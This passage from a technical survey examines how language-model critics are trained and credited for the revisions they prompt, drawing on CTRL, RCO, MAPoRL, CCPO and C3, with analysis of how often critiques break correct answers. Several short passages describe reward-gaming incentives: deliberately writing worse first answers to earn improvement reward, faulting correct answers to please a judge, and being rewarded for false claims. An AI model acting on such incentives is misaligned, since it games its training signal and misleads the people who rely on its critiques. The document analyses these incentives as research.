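How the critiques worked is less certain. Programs revised after a CTRL critique were less similar to the originals (mean score 0.31) than programs revised after the model's own critique (0.48). Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the critic will recommend major changes. The critic may also often get the reasoner to start again, as the hints for completely failed programs had recommended, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any diagnosis. The repair rate of 5.1% is lower than the 7.88% success rate of first attempts, though a fair comparison would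 use only the problems on which the first attempt failed. CTRL's results include no control in which the reasoner simply writes a new program.

One critique printed in the paper shows the difficulty. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts twice any substring that meets both. The critic mentions this overlap, which is the actual error, but then falsely claims that the program fails to consider every substring, and recommends nested loops that examine each one in turn. Following that advice would produce correct counts, but more slowly. If the revised program passed its tests, training would reward the false claim along with the true one.

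Slower revisions may be typical. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's critic timed out, compared with 10.5% of the original programs. The refinement reward also barely improved the critic's verdicts. Their F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

Later work has added a reward for the verdict. *RefCritic* (2025) trains a critic for mathematics on both the accuracy of its judgement and the effect on the revised solution. WebLoop does the same for web pages, and Meng and colleagues also measured how well the refinement reward works by itself. They trained several versions of a model with 9 billion parameters on the same tasks and scored its first and revised pages on two benchmarks:

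| What training rewarded | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages only, revision without a critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Pages, and critiques by the revised page | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Pages, and critiques by verdicts first, then mainly by the revised page | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

With the refinement reward alone, a critique and revision added 11.9 points on WebGen-Bench, while revising without a critique added 4.1. On WebRise, revising without a critique added more, 4.4 points against 3.7 with one. The model uses the same weights to write, criticise and revise the pages, so changing the critic's reward also changes how the model writes and revises. Even so, the WebRise result shows that rewarding a critic for correct revisions can leave a model no better than if it had only learned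 to revise.

### RCO: when there is no oracle

For a summary or a conversation, no test decides whether the revised text is correct. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace the oracle with a judge, a language model that compares the revised answer with the first one. They call their method RCO, for refinement-oriented critique optimisation. A critique's reward is its critique utility, the probability that the judge prefers a revision made after reading it:

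$$\mathrm{CU}(c\mid x,y)=P\big(y'\succ y\big)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s(y'_j,y),\qquad y'_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,c)$$

The score $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 if it finds the two answers equally good, and 0 if it prefers the first answer. The critic writes four critiques of every first answer, and the reasoner writes five revisions for each critique. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each pair in both orders, and each critique's reward is the average of ten judgements. With 8,000 first answers per critic, the method needs 320,000 judgements for each critic (calculated).

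RCO collects all the critiques before training starts. If a critic maximises average utility minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the starting model $p$, the best possible critic $p^*$ has a known form:

$$\log\frac{p^*(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid x,y)}=\frac{\mathrm{CU}(c\mid x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z,\qquad Z\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{CU}(c_i\mid x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The left side is the change in the critique's log-probability, and $N$ is the number of critiques, here four. Training adjusts the critic to minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

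As in a group-relative scheme, a critique's target probability depends on the other critiques written for the same answer. Suppose four critiques have utilities of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the value the researchers used, the target makes the best critique about 3.9 times more likely and the second-best about 14 times less likely (calculated), even though the judge usually preferred the revisions that the second-best led to. The targets are also sensitive to chance. If one of five revisions had turned out better instead of worse, the critique's utility would rise by 0.2, and its target probability relative to another critique's would be 7.4 times as high.

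### What RCO gained over judging critiques directly

The obvious alternative is to show the judge two critiques and ask which is better. Yu, Xiang and colleagues trained a second set of critics on such preferences, with five times as many first answers so that both methods used the same number of judgements. They tested both on 2,500 new prompts covering dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. GPT-4 compared one revision per critique with the first answer, which gave these critique utilities as percentages:

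| Model trained as the critic | Before training | Direct preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

RCO beat critics trained on direct preferences by 4.6 to 11.4 points. Those critics scored between 72.3 and 74.2, while revisions written without any critique scored 72.6, so the critics added almost nothing to what the reasoners could do alone.

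Because GPT-4 might favor the same responses as the training judge, problems with known correct answers are a better check. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, 42.1% of first answers were correct. This rose to 54.4% after revision without a critique, 60.8% with critiques from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct trained on direct preferences, and 71.0% with critiques from the same model trained by RCO. On GPQA Diamond, the corresponding figures were 27.7%, 29.6%, 25.8% and 30.1%, so RCO barely improved on revision without a critique.

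Three doctoral students also compared the two methods on 200 answers, without a judge model. They preferred RCO's critiques in 38.0% of cases and the other critiques in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%. Constructive suggestions were a prominent reason for preferring RCO's critiques. Pairs of students agreed on 59% to 63% of the critiques and on 74% to 80% of the revisions. The higher agreement on revisions is an argument for RCO's approach, since even people find it easier to agree on which answer is better than on which critique is better.

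### What changes when a judge's preference replaces correctness

A judge can give credit for partial progress. When the reasoner never solves a problem, an oracle's rewards provide no training signal for the critic, but a judge may still rate some failed revisions above others.

The judge only compares two answers, so the one it prefers may still be wrong. If the reasoner keeps its wrong answer of 15 cakes but sets out its working more neatly, the judge might prefer the revision and reward the critique. A small improvement also gets the same score as a large one, since the score records only which answer the judge preferred.

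The two rewards also differ when a critique leaves a correct answer alone. Suppose the first answer to the baker's problem is 13 and the critique correctly advises no change. The refinement reward gives this critique the full 1, but critique utility gives it 0.5 because an unchanged answer counts as a tie. A critique that asks for a longer explanation could earn 1 if the judge prefers longer explanations, so critique utility could reward the critic for finding fault with correct answers. This follows from the formula, but it is hypothetical for RCO's own critics.

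An oracle can err as well, for example when a wrong program passes incomplete tests, but a judge's errors are likely to be more systematic. Yu, Xiang and colleagues retrained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with other judges and compared the results with the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements:

| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench | Critique utility after training |
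|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 |
| The untrained critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 89.3% | 83.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |

A judge barely better than chance gave clearly worse results, but beyond about 70% accuracy the choice of judge made little difference. The most accurate judge produced a slightly weaker critic than GPT-4o did. Since GPT-4 scored the final critics, part of GPT-4o's advantage could come from agreement between the two related models. Averaging over ten judgements removes random errors, but not a shared preference for longer or more polished answers.

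A judge's preference, like an oracle's verdict, doesn't establish that the critique caused the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tests a critic rewarded only when a judge preferred the revised text. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, its critiques raised the reasoner's score by 2.11 points. The reasoner gained 0.97 points when it revised without a critique, so nearly half of the improvement might have happened anyway. A critic trained on the paper's own, stricter reward raised the score by 2.78 points.

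## Influence: what the critique changed

The refinement reward credits the critique for a correct revision. A single round of the loop can't confirm that the critique caused the revision to be correct, because the oracle scores only what the reasoner wrote after reading the critique, not what it would have written without the critique. Researchers who train teams of language models have the same problem with every message, and most of the methods below come from their work.

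### Three measures of influence

As before, $q(c)$ is the probability that the reasoner revises correctly after reading critique $c$, and $R(y)$ is the oracle's result for the first answer. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the reasoner answers correctly if it simply tries again without a critique. Two measures follow:

$$\text{after minus before}=q(c)-R(y),\qquad \text{counterfactual credit}=q(c)-q_0$$

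Suppose the first answer is wrong, and a retry would fix it 40% of the time without the critique and 50% of the time with it. The critique scores 0.5 on the before-and-after measure and 0.1 on the counterfactual measure.

The two measures can have opposite signs. If the first answer is correct and the reasoner keeps it in 90% of retries without the critique and 98% of retries with the critique, the before-and-after measure gives −0.02 and the counterfactual measure gives +0.08. The before-and-after measure can't give a positive score when the first answer is already correct, even if the critique helped the reasoner keep it.

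The measures make different assumptions about what would have happened without the critique. Subtracting the score before the critique from the score after it assumes that the first answer would have stood, which is true of a system that requests a revision only when a critic objects. Zhang notes that, in general, credit has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the alternative action, how the attempt continues after it, and what scores the result. A critic's reported gain over the first answer is therefore a different quantity from its gain over a retry.

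The remaining measure, one agent's share of a team's result, goes back to the difference rewards of Wolpert and Tumer (2001). *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes these as replacing one agent's action with a fixed default and comparing the team's results. COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compares the action with an average over all the actions the agent could have taken at that moment. That works for a game with a few possible moves, but a language model could write too many different critiques to list.

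Assigning credit by removing one agent at a time doesn't always divide it sensibly. Suppose two critics both notice the broken eggs, and the reasoner succeeds 70% of the time with at least one critique and 40% with neither. Removing either critic alone changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0, although together they raised the success rate by 0.3. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined, which gives each critic 0.15. Computing it requires a separate run for every combination of agents.

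### Why subtracting a baseline often changes nothing

In the example with 0.5 and 0.1, the refinement reward is 0.4 too high as a measure of the critique's influence, but the excess doesn't affect what the critic learns on average.

Let $b$ be any number that doesn't depend on the critique, such as $R(y)$ or $q_0$. Subtracting it from the reward adds a term to the policy gradient whose average is

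$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[b\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)\big]=b\sum_c\nabla_\phi\,\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)=b\,\nabla_\phi\sum_c\pi_\phi(c\mid x,y)=b\,\nabla_\phi 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible critiques of an answer add up to 1, so training can't make them all more likely at once. A bonus that every one of these critiques receives therefore cancels out.

With group-relative advantages, the subtracted amount cancels exactly even in a single group, as it did for WebLoop, if all the critiques address the same question and first answer. Subtracting 0.4 from the rewards of the four critiques of the baker's answer also lowers their mean by 0.4, so their advantages stay at +1.73 and −0.58.

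Counterfactual credit and the refinement reward thus give the critic the same update, as long as $q_0$ has the same value for the whole group. In this sense, group-relative training already uses samples to estimate the baseline that COMA computes by listing every action.

Estimating $q_0$ from a fresh retry for each critique leaves the average update unchanged but makes it noisier. In the example, the variance of the reward rises from 0.25 to 0.49 (calculated), because the reward now includes random variation from the retry as well as the revision.

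The result also requires that the baseline not depend on anything the trained model chose. If one model writes both the first answer and the revision, and the whole attempt is rewarded by how much the answer improves, the model can earn more by starting with a worse answer. Some forms of correction bonus create the same incentive.

### When the baseline does matter

If a group mixes different first answers, the refinement reward partly measures how easy each answer was to fix. For example, a retry might fix one answer 80% of the time with or without its critique, while another answer's critique raises the rate from 10% to 30%. On average, the useless critique then scores 0.25 above the group's mean and the useful one 0.25 below. Counterfactual credit, which subtracts the success rate without the critique, reverses the order, putting the useless critique 0.1 below the mean and the useful one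 0.1 above.

This error averages out over many groups because every critique of the easy answer gets the same undeserved bonus. It is noise rather than bias, but in this example the noise is larger than the effect the critic should learn from. CTRL avoids this noise by comparing only critiques of the same program.

Absolute success rates cause more trouble when they are used to filter critiques. Suppose a researcher keeps the critiques after which at least half of the revisions succeed, and trains a new critic to imitate them. That rule keeps the useless critique at 80% and discards the useful one at 30%. Requiring an improvement of 10 points over a bare retry would keep the useful critique and discard the useless one. The cancellation doesn't fix the first rule, because the threshold applies to the absolute score and so changes which examples remain.

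The baseline also matters when several models train on one reward. Each model's average update is still correct while the others stay fixed, but its reward also varies with their choices. Chen and colleagues mention Dr. MAS, a study that traced unstable training to a single baseline shared by agents whose rewards were distributed differently. Some systems, such as MarsRL, avoid this by giving each role its own reward. Training the reasoner can also raise $q_0$, so the final accuracy may improve while the critic contributes less, which can be detected only with a control that omits the critique.

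The last case is the choice of whether to criticise at all. Suppose every critique the critic might write lowers the reasoner's success rate from 40% to 30%. The critiques all score the same on average, so their advantages average to zero and training doesn't teach the critic to stop. Subtracting $q_0$, the success rate without a critique, doesn't help, because every critique then scores −0.1 on average and subtracting the group's mean removes that penalty.

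The group has to include silence as one of the alternatives. Silence would then receive an average reward of 0.4, against 0.3 for the critiques, so the critic would learn to prefer it. A separate decision about whether to call the critic could use $q(c)-q_0$ directly, minus a penalty for the call. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, searched 84 works collected up to May 2026 and found no method that trains a related decision, namely when a team of agents should stop working.

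### Influence without a direction

All the measures so far have a sign, so a critique that breaks a correct answer gets negative credit. Another tradition measures only how much one agent changes another's behaviour. Jaques and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2019, in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation*, as an extra reward for agents that act together. Chen and colleagues use a version of it for language models, the mutual information between a message and the response to it:

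$$I(J;Y\mid h)=H(Y\mid h)-H(Y\mid J,h)$$

Here $J$ is the message, $Y$ is the response and $h$ is what the sender had read. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the response that follows.

Nothing in the formula distinguishes a better response from a worse one. Let $Y$ be simply whether the revised answer is correct, and suppose the critic chooses equally often between an empty critique and a substantial one:

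| Case (invented) | Success after the empty critique | Success after the substantial critique | Mutual information | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique repairs | 40% | 80% | 0.12 bits | +0.4 |
| The critique breaks | 60% | 20% | 0.12 bits | −0.4 |

Using this measure as the training signal would reward the two critics equally. It would also reward a critic for persuading the reasoner to rewrite sound answers at random, as long as different critiques produced different rewrites.

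Estimates of mutual information from small samples are also too high. By Chen and colleagues' correction, four messages with four responses each would appear to carry about 0.14 bits even if the reasoner ignored all of them (calculated). That is more than the true influence in the table. Chen and colleagues use the measure only as a diagnostic, not as a training signal, since a value near zero suggests that the reader ignores the message.

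### MAPoRL: credit for what happens later in the discussion

In the method of Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Every model is therefore both reasoner and critic. A trained verifier scores each answer with an estimate of the probability that it is correct, and the influence-aware reward for agent $a$'s answer at turn $t$ is

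$$R(q,s_{ta})=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V(q,s_{ta})+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac1A\sum_{j=1}^{A}V(q,s_{t'j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}\right]$$

Here $V$ is the verifier's score, $s_{t'j}$ is agent $j$'s answer at turn $t'$, $A$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later turns. With two turns and $\gamma=1$, a first-turn answer that scores 0.2 earns 0.55 if the second-turn answers average 0.9. An agent can therefore earn a moderate reward for a wrong answer if the other agents reach good answers after reading it.

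Despite its name, the formula does not measure influence, because it does not account for how the other agents would have done without the answer. An agent working with strong agents earns a high reward whatever it writes. The baseline result makes this problem less serious. Park and colleagues train with PPO, which subtracts a value network's prediction of the reward, based on the discussion so far. If that prediction is accurate, it can offset the benefit of working with strong agents.

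They also tested explicit rewards for influence. An agent receives a bonus when the majority moves from a wrong answer to a right one, and an equal penalty when the majority moves from right to wrong. The amount is $\beta_1$ if the agent's own answer was right and $\beta_0$ if it was wrong. Unlike mutual information, these rewards can be positive or negative, but they still credit an agent when the majority would have switched anyway. They also penalize an agent that gave the right answer but failed to convince the others.

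Park and colleagues report that raising $\beta_0$ from 0 to 2 improved constructive influence by 17.2%, while raising $\beta_1$ did not help. Both claims are doubtful. The 17.2% is a rise from 0.0151 to 0.0177 as a share of responses, or about a quarter of a percentage point, and under the paper's definitions that quantity belongs to $\beta_1$. In the $\beta_0$ cases, changes for the worse still outnumbered changes for the better, though the gap narrowed from 2.3 to 2.0 points. Park and colleagues call the gains from the rewards in longer discussions relatively modest.

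The evidence is better for training on discussion as a whole. Three copies of Phi-3, a small open model, were trained on a language-inference task and then tested on school arithmetic problems. Their score rose from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns of discussion, while that of untrained copies fell from the same starting point to 64.0%. Park and colleagues also tested arithmetic-trained models on the question alone, without the other agents' answers. The trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1%, and the untrained one 60.9%. So the improvement came from how the models used the discussion rather than from better arithmetic.

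A control run by Park and colleagues shows the risk of filtering on absolute scores. They collected 12,800 discussions from the untrained model, kept the 1,280 with correct final votes and the highest verifier scores, and trained the model to imitate them. Accuracy at the third turn fell by 11.4 points. They suspect that imitation needs far more data, but the filter also could not separate discussions whose messages led to the right answer from those that would have reached it anyway.

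### CCPO: removing one agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, take away an agent and see what the rest can do. In their two-agent system, a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. CCPO, their method, runs the pair and then asks the Solver to answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the difference:

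$$\Delta_1=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}$$

The solo run corresponds to a bare retry in the critic's loop, although the Solver has no first answer to revise.

Li and colleagues argue that a shared reward encourages free-riding, since a Thinker that contributes nothing is still rewarded whenever the Solver succeeds. But they also prove the baseline result above and apply it to CCPO. If the solo run doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, subtracting its reward leaves the Thinker's average gradient unchanged. A Thinker whose messages made no difference would receive an average update of zero with or without the subtraction.

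Subtracting the solo result can change the noise. They show that the variance is lowest with a particular baseline $b^*$, an average of the reward that gives more weight to messages with large gradients. Compared with a shared reward from which nothing is subtracted, CCPO reduces the variance if its solo result is closer to $b^*$ than zero is. But their main experiments use the group-relative scheme from *DeepSeekMath*, which already subtracts the group's mean. CCPO also draws a fresh solo run for each joint run, which adds noise in the way calculated earlier.

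The method also passes the difference through a curve that flattens extreme values. This doesn't alter which messages come out ahead. If $f$ is any rising curve and the Solver alone succeeds with probability $s$, the average shaped reward is a straight line in the message's own success probability, with slope

$$(1-s)\,[f(1)-f(0)]+s\,[f(0)-f(-1)]>0$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the shaping can change the relative weight of easy and hard questions, but not the ranking of the messages written for one question.

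The results are consistent with CCPO's average update being close to that of the shared reward. Under the group-relative scheme, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons and lost in 5. With pairs of identical models trained under another algorithm, GSPO, it won 4 of 10 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 3. In the group-relative comparisons, CCPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but the differences on AMC23, a smaller set, ranged from +15 to −12.5 points. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn against reading much into small differences.

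They also removed the Thinker after training, which measures its average influence directly:

| Model in both roles | Thinker and Solver | Solver alone | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61.0% | 56.4% | 4.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 52.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 points |

The Solver could reach most of the team's accuracy alone, so a reward equal to that accuracy would greatly overstate the Thinker's contribution. A check like this requires subtracting the Solver's solo accuracy, because readers of the results need to know the size of the effect, even though it isn't needed for the training update.

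### Running the counterfactual

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, keeps the agent and replaces one of its messages. Their teams communicate only in text, so the written record of a run contains everything a later agent reads. They restore the record up to the chosen point, sample $n$ alternative messages from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average final reward after message $j$, and every message gets the same number of continuations, its credit is

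$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\hat Q_j-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat Q_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary group-relative comparison multiplied by a constant, so CTRL already makes this counterfactual comparison within its groups of eight critiques, using one continuation per critique. CTRL's credit differs only by a factor of 8/7 and any division by the standard deviation. Even so, in Zhang's pool of 84 works on teams of agents, C3 was the only method that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

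Chen and colleagues criticise methods such as CCPO because removing a message changes what the later agents read. A reasoner that is promised feedback but given an empty space may do worse than one that is simply asked to try again. Suppose a reasoner succeeds 40% of the time when asked to try again, 30% with the empty space and 50% with the critique. The critique then gets a credit of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and more runs don't correct the error. Chen and colleagues prove that the error is at most the range of possible results multiplied by how far the removal shifts the distribution of what the later agent reads.

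They also acknowledge that the error is the same for every alternative message at that point, so it doesn't affect how the messages rank. By the baseline result, it doesn't affect the average update either. The criticism applies when someone compares credit across agents or across points in a run, or uses credit to decide whether a critic is worth calling.

C3's advantage over predicting the credit is clearer. Chen and colleagues tested several estimates on a team in which one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem. Their reference came from 16 fresh continuations after each alternative plan, and two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. C3 with four continuations ranked the plans with a correlation of 0.69 to the reference, while a network trained to predict each plan's value reached only 0.29. This supports Xie and colleagues' decision to drop the value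 network in CTRL, though the test used plans, not critiques.

The method works less well in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into halves and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages alike:

| Team | Agreement between halves | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance with four continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
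| The same two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, solver and final checker | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The decline comes mostly from the third column. A plan makes less difference to the final answer when a solver and a checker follow it than when only a solver does, perhaps because later agents recover from its faults. To match the agreement of the two-agent team, the three-agent team would need about 18 continuations in each half instead of 2 (calculated). A critic in the middle of a long process may have the same problem. Its critique can be correct and useful to the next agent but have almost no effect on the final result.

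Chen and colleagues also trained the two-agent team with C3. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when trained with MAGRPO, which gives each whole run one score and compares eight independent runs. The average gradients of the two methods should be similar, so the gap probably comes from gradient noise. C3 compares solutions written from the same plan, while MAGRPO compares solutions written from different plans.

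The gap may not be the same size in other settings. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%. C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. C3 regenerates only the messages after the point it examines, so it used 120 million training tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO, a method with a value network.

All this depends on restoring everything that affects the outcome. Restoring the text is enough when there is only a question, an answer and a critique. But an agent that edits files or buys goods on a website makes changes that its conversation may not record. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden variable determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt succeeds. The same records would be consistent with the action helping or harming, so no analysis of the text can recover even the sign of the effect.

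### Did this critique cause this revision?

Success rates are averages, but the first premise is about a particular critique and a particular revision. In the example with success rates of 40% and 50%, the share of correct revisions that needed the critique could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if the critique never spoils a retry that would have succeeded without it. It is 100% if all the retries that would have succeeded without the critique now fail, which could happen if the critique leads the reasoner to try an entirely different approach.

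Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, narrow down the effect of a single decision by reusing random numbers. A language model draws a random number for each token it samples. Their method, TWICE, labels these numbers by turn and line, changes one decision, and reruns the rest of the attempt with the same numbers. If the decision hardly affects what follows, the model writes the same continuation and the two results tie.

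Sharing the random numbers doesn't bias the credit, since each attempt on its own is still an ordinary sample. It reduces the noise. The next table shows what this could mean for the critique that raises success from 40% to 50%, with one revision and one retry per comparison:

| Random numbers | Only the revision succeeds | Only the retry succeeds | Same result | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
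| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Shared, best possible case | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.09 |

Surio and colleagues tested the idea on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. With shared random numbers, credit had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% when the alternative attempt drew its own. A 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question sets was 42.7%, compared with 40.3% under a method that used independent random numbers and generated the same amount of text. Sharing random numbers may help less with critiques than with search queries, because a critique can change the reasoner's text from the first line, after which the shared numbers no longer select the same words.

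### Progress as another policy sees it

Credit for a change in the chance of success is also an established way to reward a reasoner's own steps. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, credit a step by how much it raises the chance that another policy, called the prover, will finish the solution correctly:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

$V^{\mu}(s)$ is the prover's chance of success from the solution so far, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance after step $a$. If the prover were the policy being trained, this credit would on average give the same gradient as the final result alone, by the same argument as for the baseline. A different prover adds information about which steps help a policy that continues the solution differently.

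The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, as these invented success rates illustrate:

| Prover | Before the step | After a sound step | After a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Suitable | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| Too strong | 98% | 99% | 97% |

A prover that is too weak fails even after a sound step, and one that is too strong recovers even from a faulty step, so neither can distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover weaker than the model in training can still help that model improve.

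In the critic's training loop, the reasoner has the prover's role because its chance of success determines each critique's reward. A reasoner trained alongside the critic may be too weak at first to benefit from good critiques and later too strong to need them. The critic then learns only from questions where the reasoner's success still depends on the critique.

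## When a critique turns a correct answer wrong

The reasoner's strength also determines how much harm a critic can do, because a strong reasoner leaves few wrong answers to repair and many correct ones to break. Xie and colleagues motivated CTRL with a simulation of critics whose repair and break rates never change. Their strong critic repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, while their weak critic repairs 15% and breaks 30%. In their simulation the reasoner starts at 10% accuracy. The table adds a reasoner that starts at 80% (calculated for one round):

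| Critic | Accuracy from 10% | Accuracy from 80% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 36% | 78% | 75% |
| Weak | 20.5% | 59% | 33% |

The strong critic more than triples the weak reasoner's accuracy and costs the strong reasoner two points. Let $a$ be the initial accuracy, $\rho$ the repair rate and $\kappa$ the break rate. The round helps if it repairs more answers than it breaks:

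$$(1-a)\,\rho>a\,\kappa\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a<\frac{\rho}{\rho+\kappa}$$

This break-even point is also the level at which accuracy settles over many rounds if the rates stay constant. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the condition as a ratio. At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be 3 times the break rate, and at 95%, 19 times. A critic that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers will therefore lower the accuracy of a reasoner that is right 95% of the time, even if it repairs every wrong answer.

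The rates at which a real critic breaks correct answers and repairs wrong ones aren't fixed. Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4o to criticise programs by Qwen2.5-Coder. Accuracy rose from 7.88% to 10.67% on CodeContests but fell from 77.83% to 77.46% on the easier MBPP+, and to 74.60% after five rounds. Accuracy moved in the same directions as in the simulation, but the rates differed widely between the benchmarks. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's critiques broke 26% of the correct programs and repaired 5% of the wrong ones, compared with 5% and 17% on MBPP+ (calculated). With the CodeContests rates, accuracy on MBPP+ would have fallen to 59%.

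*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger reasoners may make errors that are harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% over three rounds of reflection, while DeepSeek's stalled at 20% after one. If the same holds when a critic prompts the correction, a better reasoner has more correct answers that a critique could turn wrong, and critiques fix a smaller share of its errors.

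Xie and colleagues conclude that critics weaker than their reasoners typically do harm, but their figures are mixed. When the critics were untrained and saw the test results, a 7-billion-parameter critic lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoner's score by 9% in relative terms, which could be a single program out of eleven. The same critic left a 32-billion-parameter reasoner's score unchanged, and a 14-billion-parameter critic improved that reasoner's score by 30%.

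### Flips measured in 2026

Reitich gives an example of how much total accuracy can leave out. In an earlier study, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after reviewing its own work. Only nine answers were wrong at the start. GPT-4 may have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of them, so it made between 8 and 17 correct answers wrong.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change for 29 open models that revised their own answers without a separate critic. Four of the results are below. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The initial accuracies and break-even points are calculated from the counts.

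| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because its starting accuracy was above its break-even point. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

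On BoolQ, Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers. Every instruction lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. When instructions pushed models more forcefully to switch answers, the extra switches turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers right. Yes-or-no questions are especially vulnerable because any switch from a correct answer makes it wrong.

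Text that isn't a critique can also lead a model to turn a correct answer wrong. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also received material written by another model.

Repairs seem to break far fewer correct answers when the diagnosis is based on better evidence. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of finding faults in logical formulas and planning problems written by language models. When a language model made the diagnosis, the repairs broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, more than they fixed. When a deterministic program made it, they broke 1.3%. On one set of logic problems, both methods repaired about 13% of all cases, so using the program did not reduce the number of repairs there. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*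 (2026) finds a similar gap for speech. Models that corrected their own transcripts without the recording broke 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free ones, depending on the data, compared with 1.0% to 2.6% when they had the audio. With the audio, they also repaired slightly fewer errors, because they made fewer changes overall.

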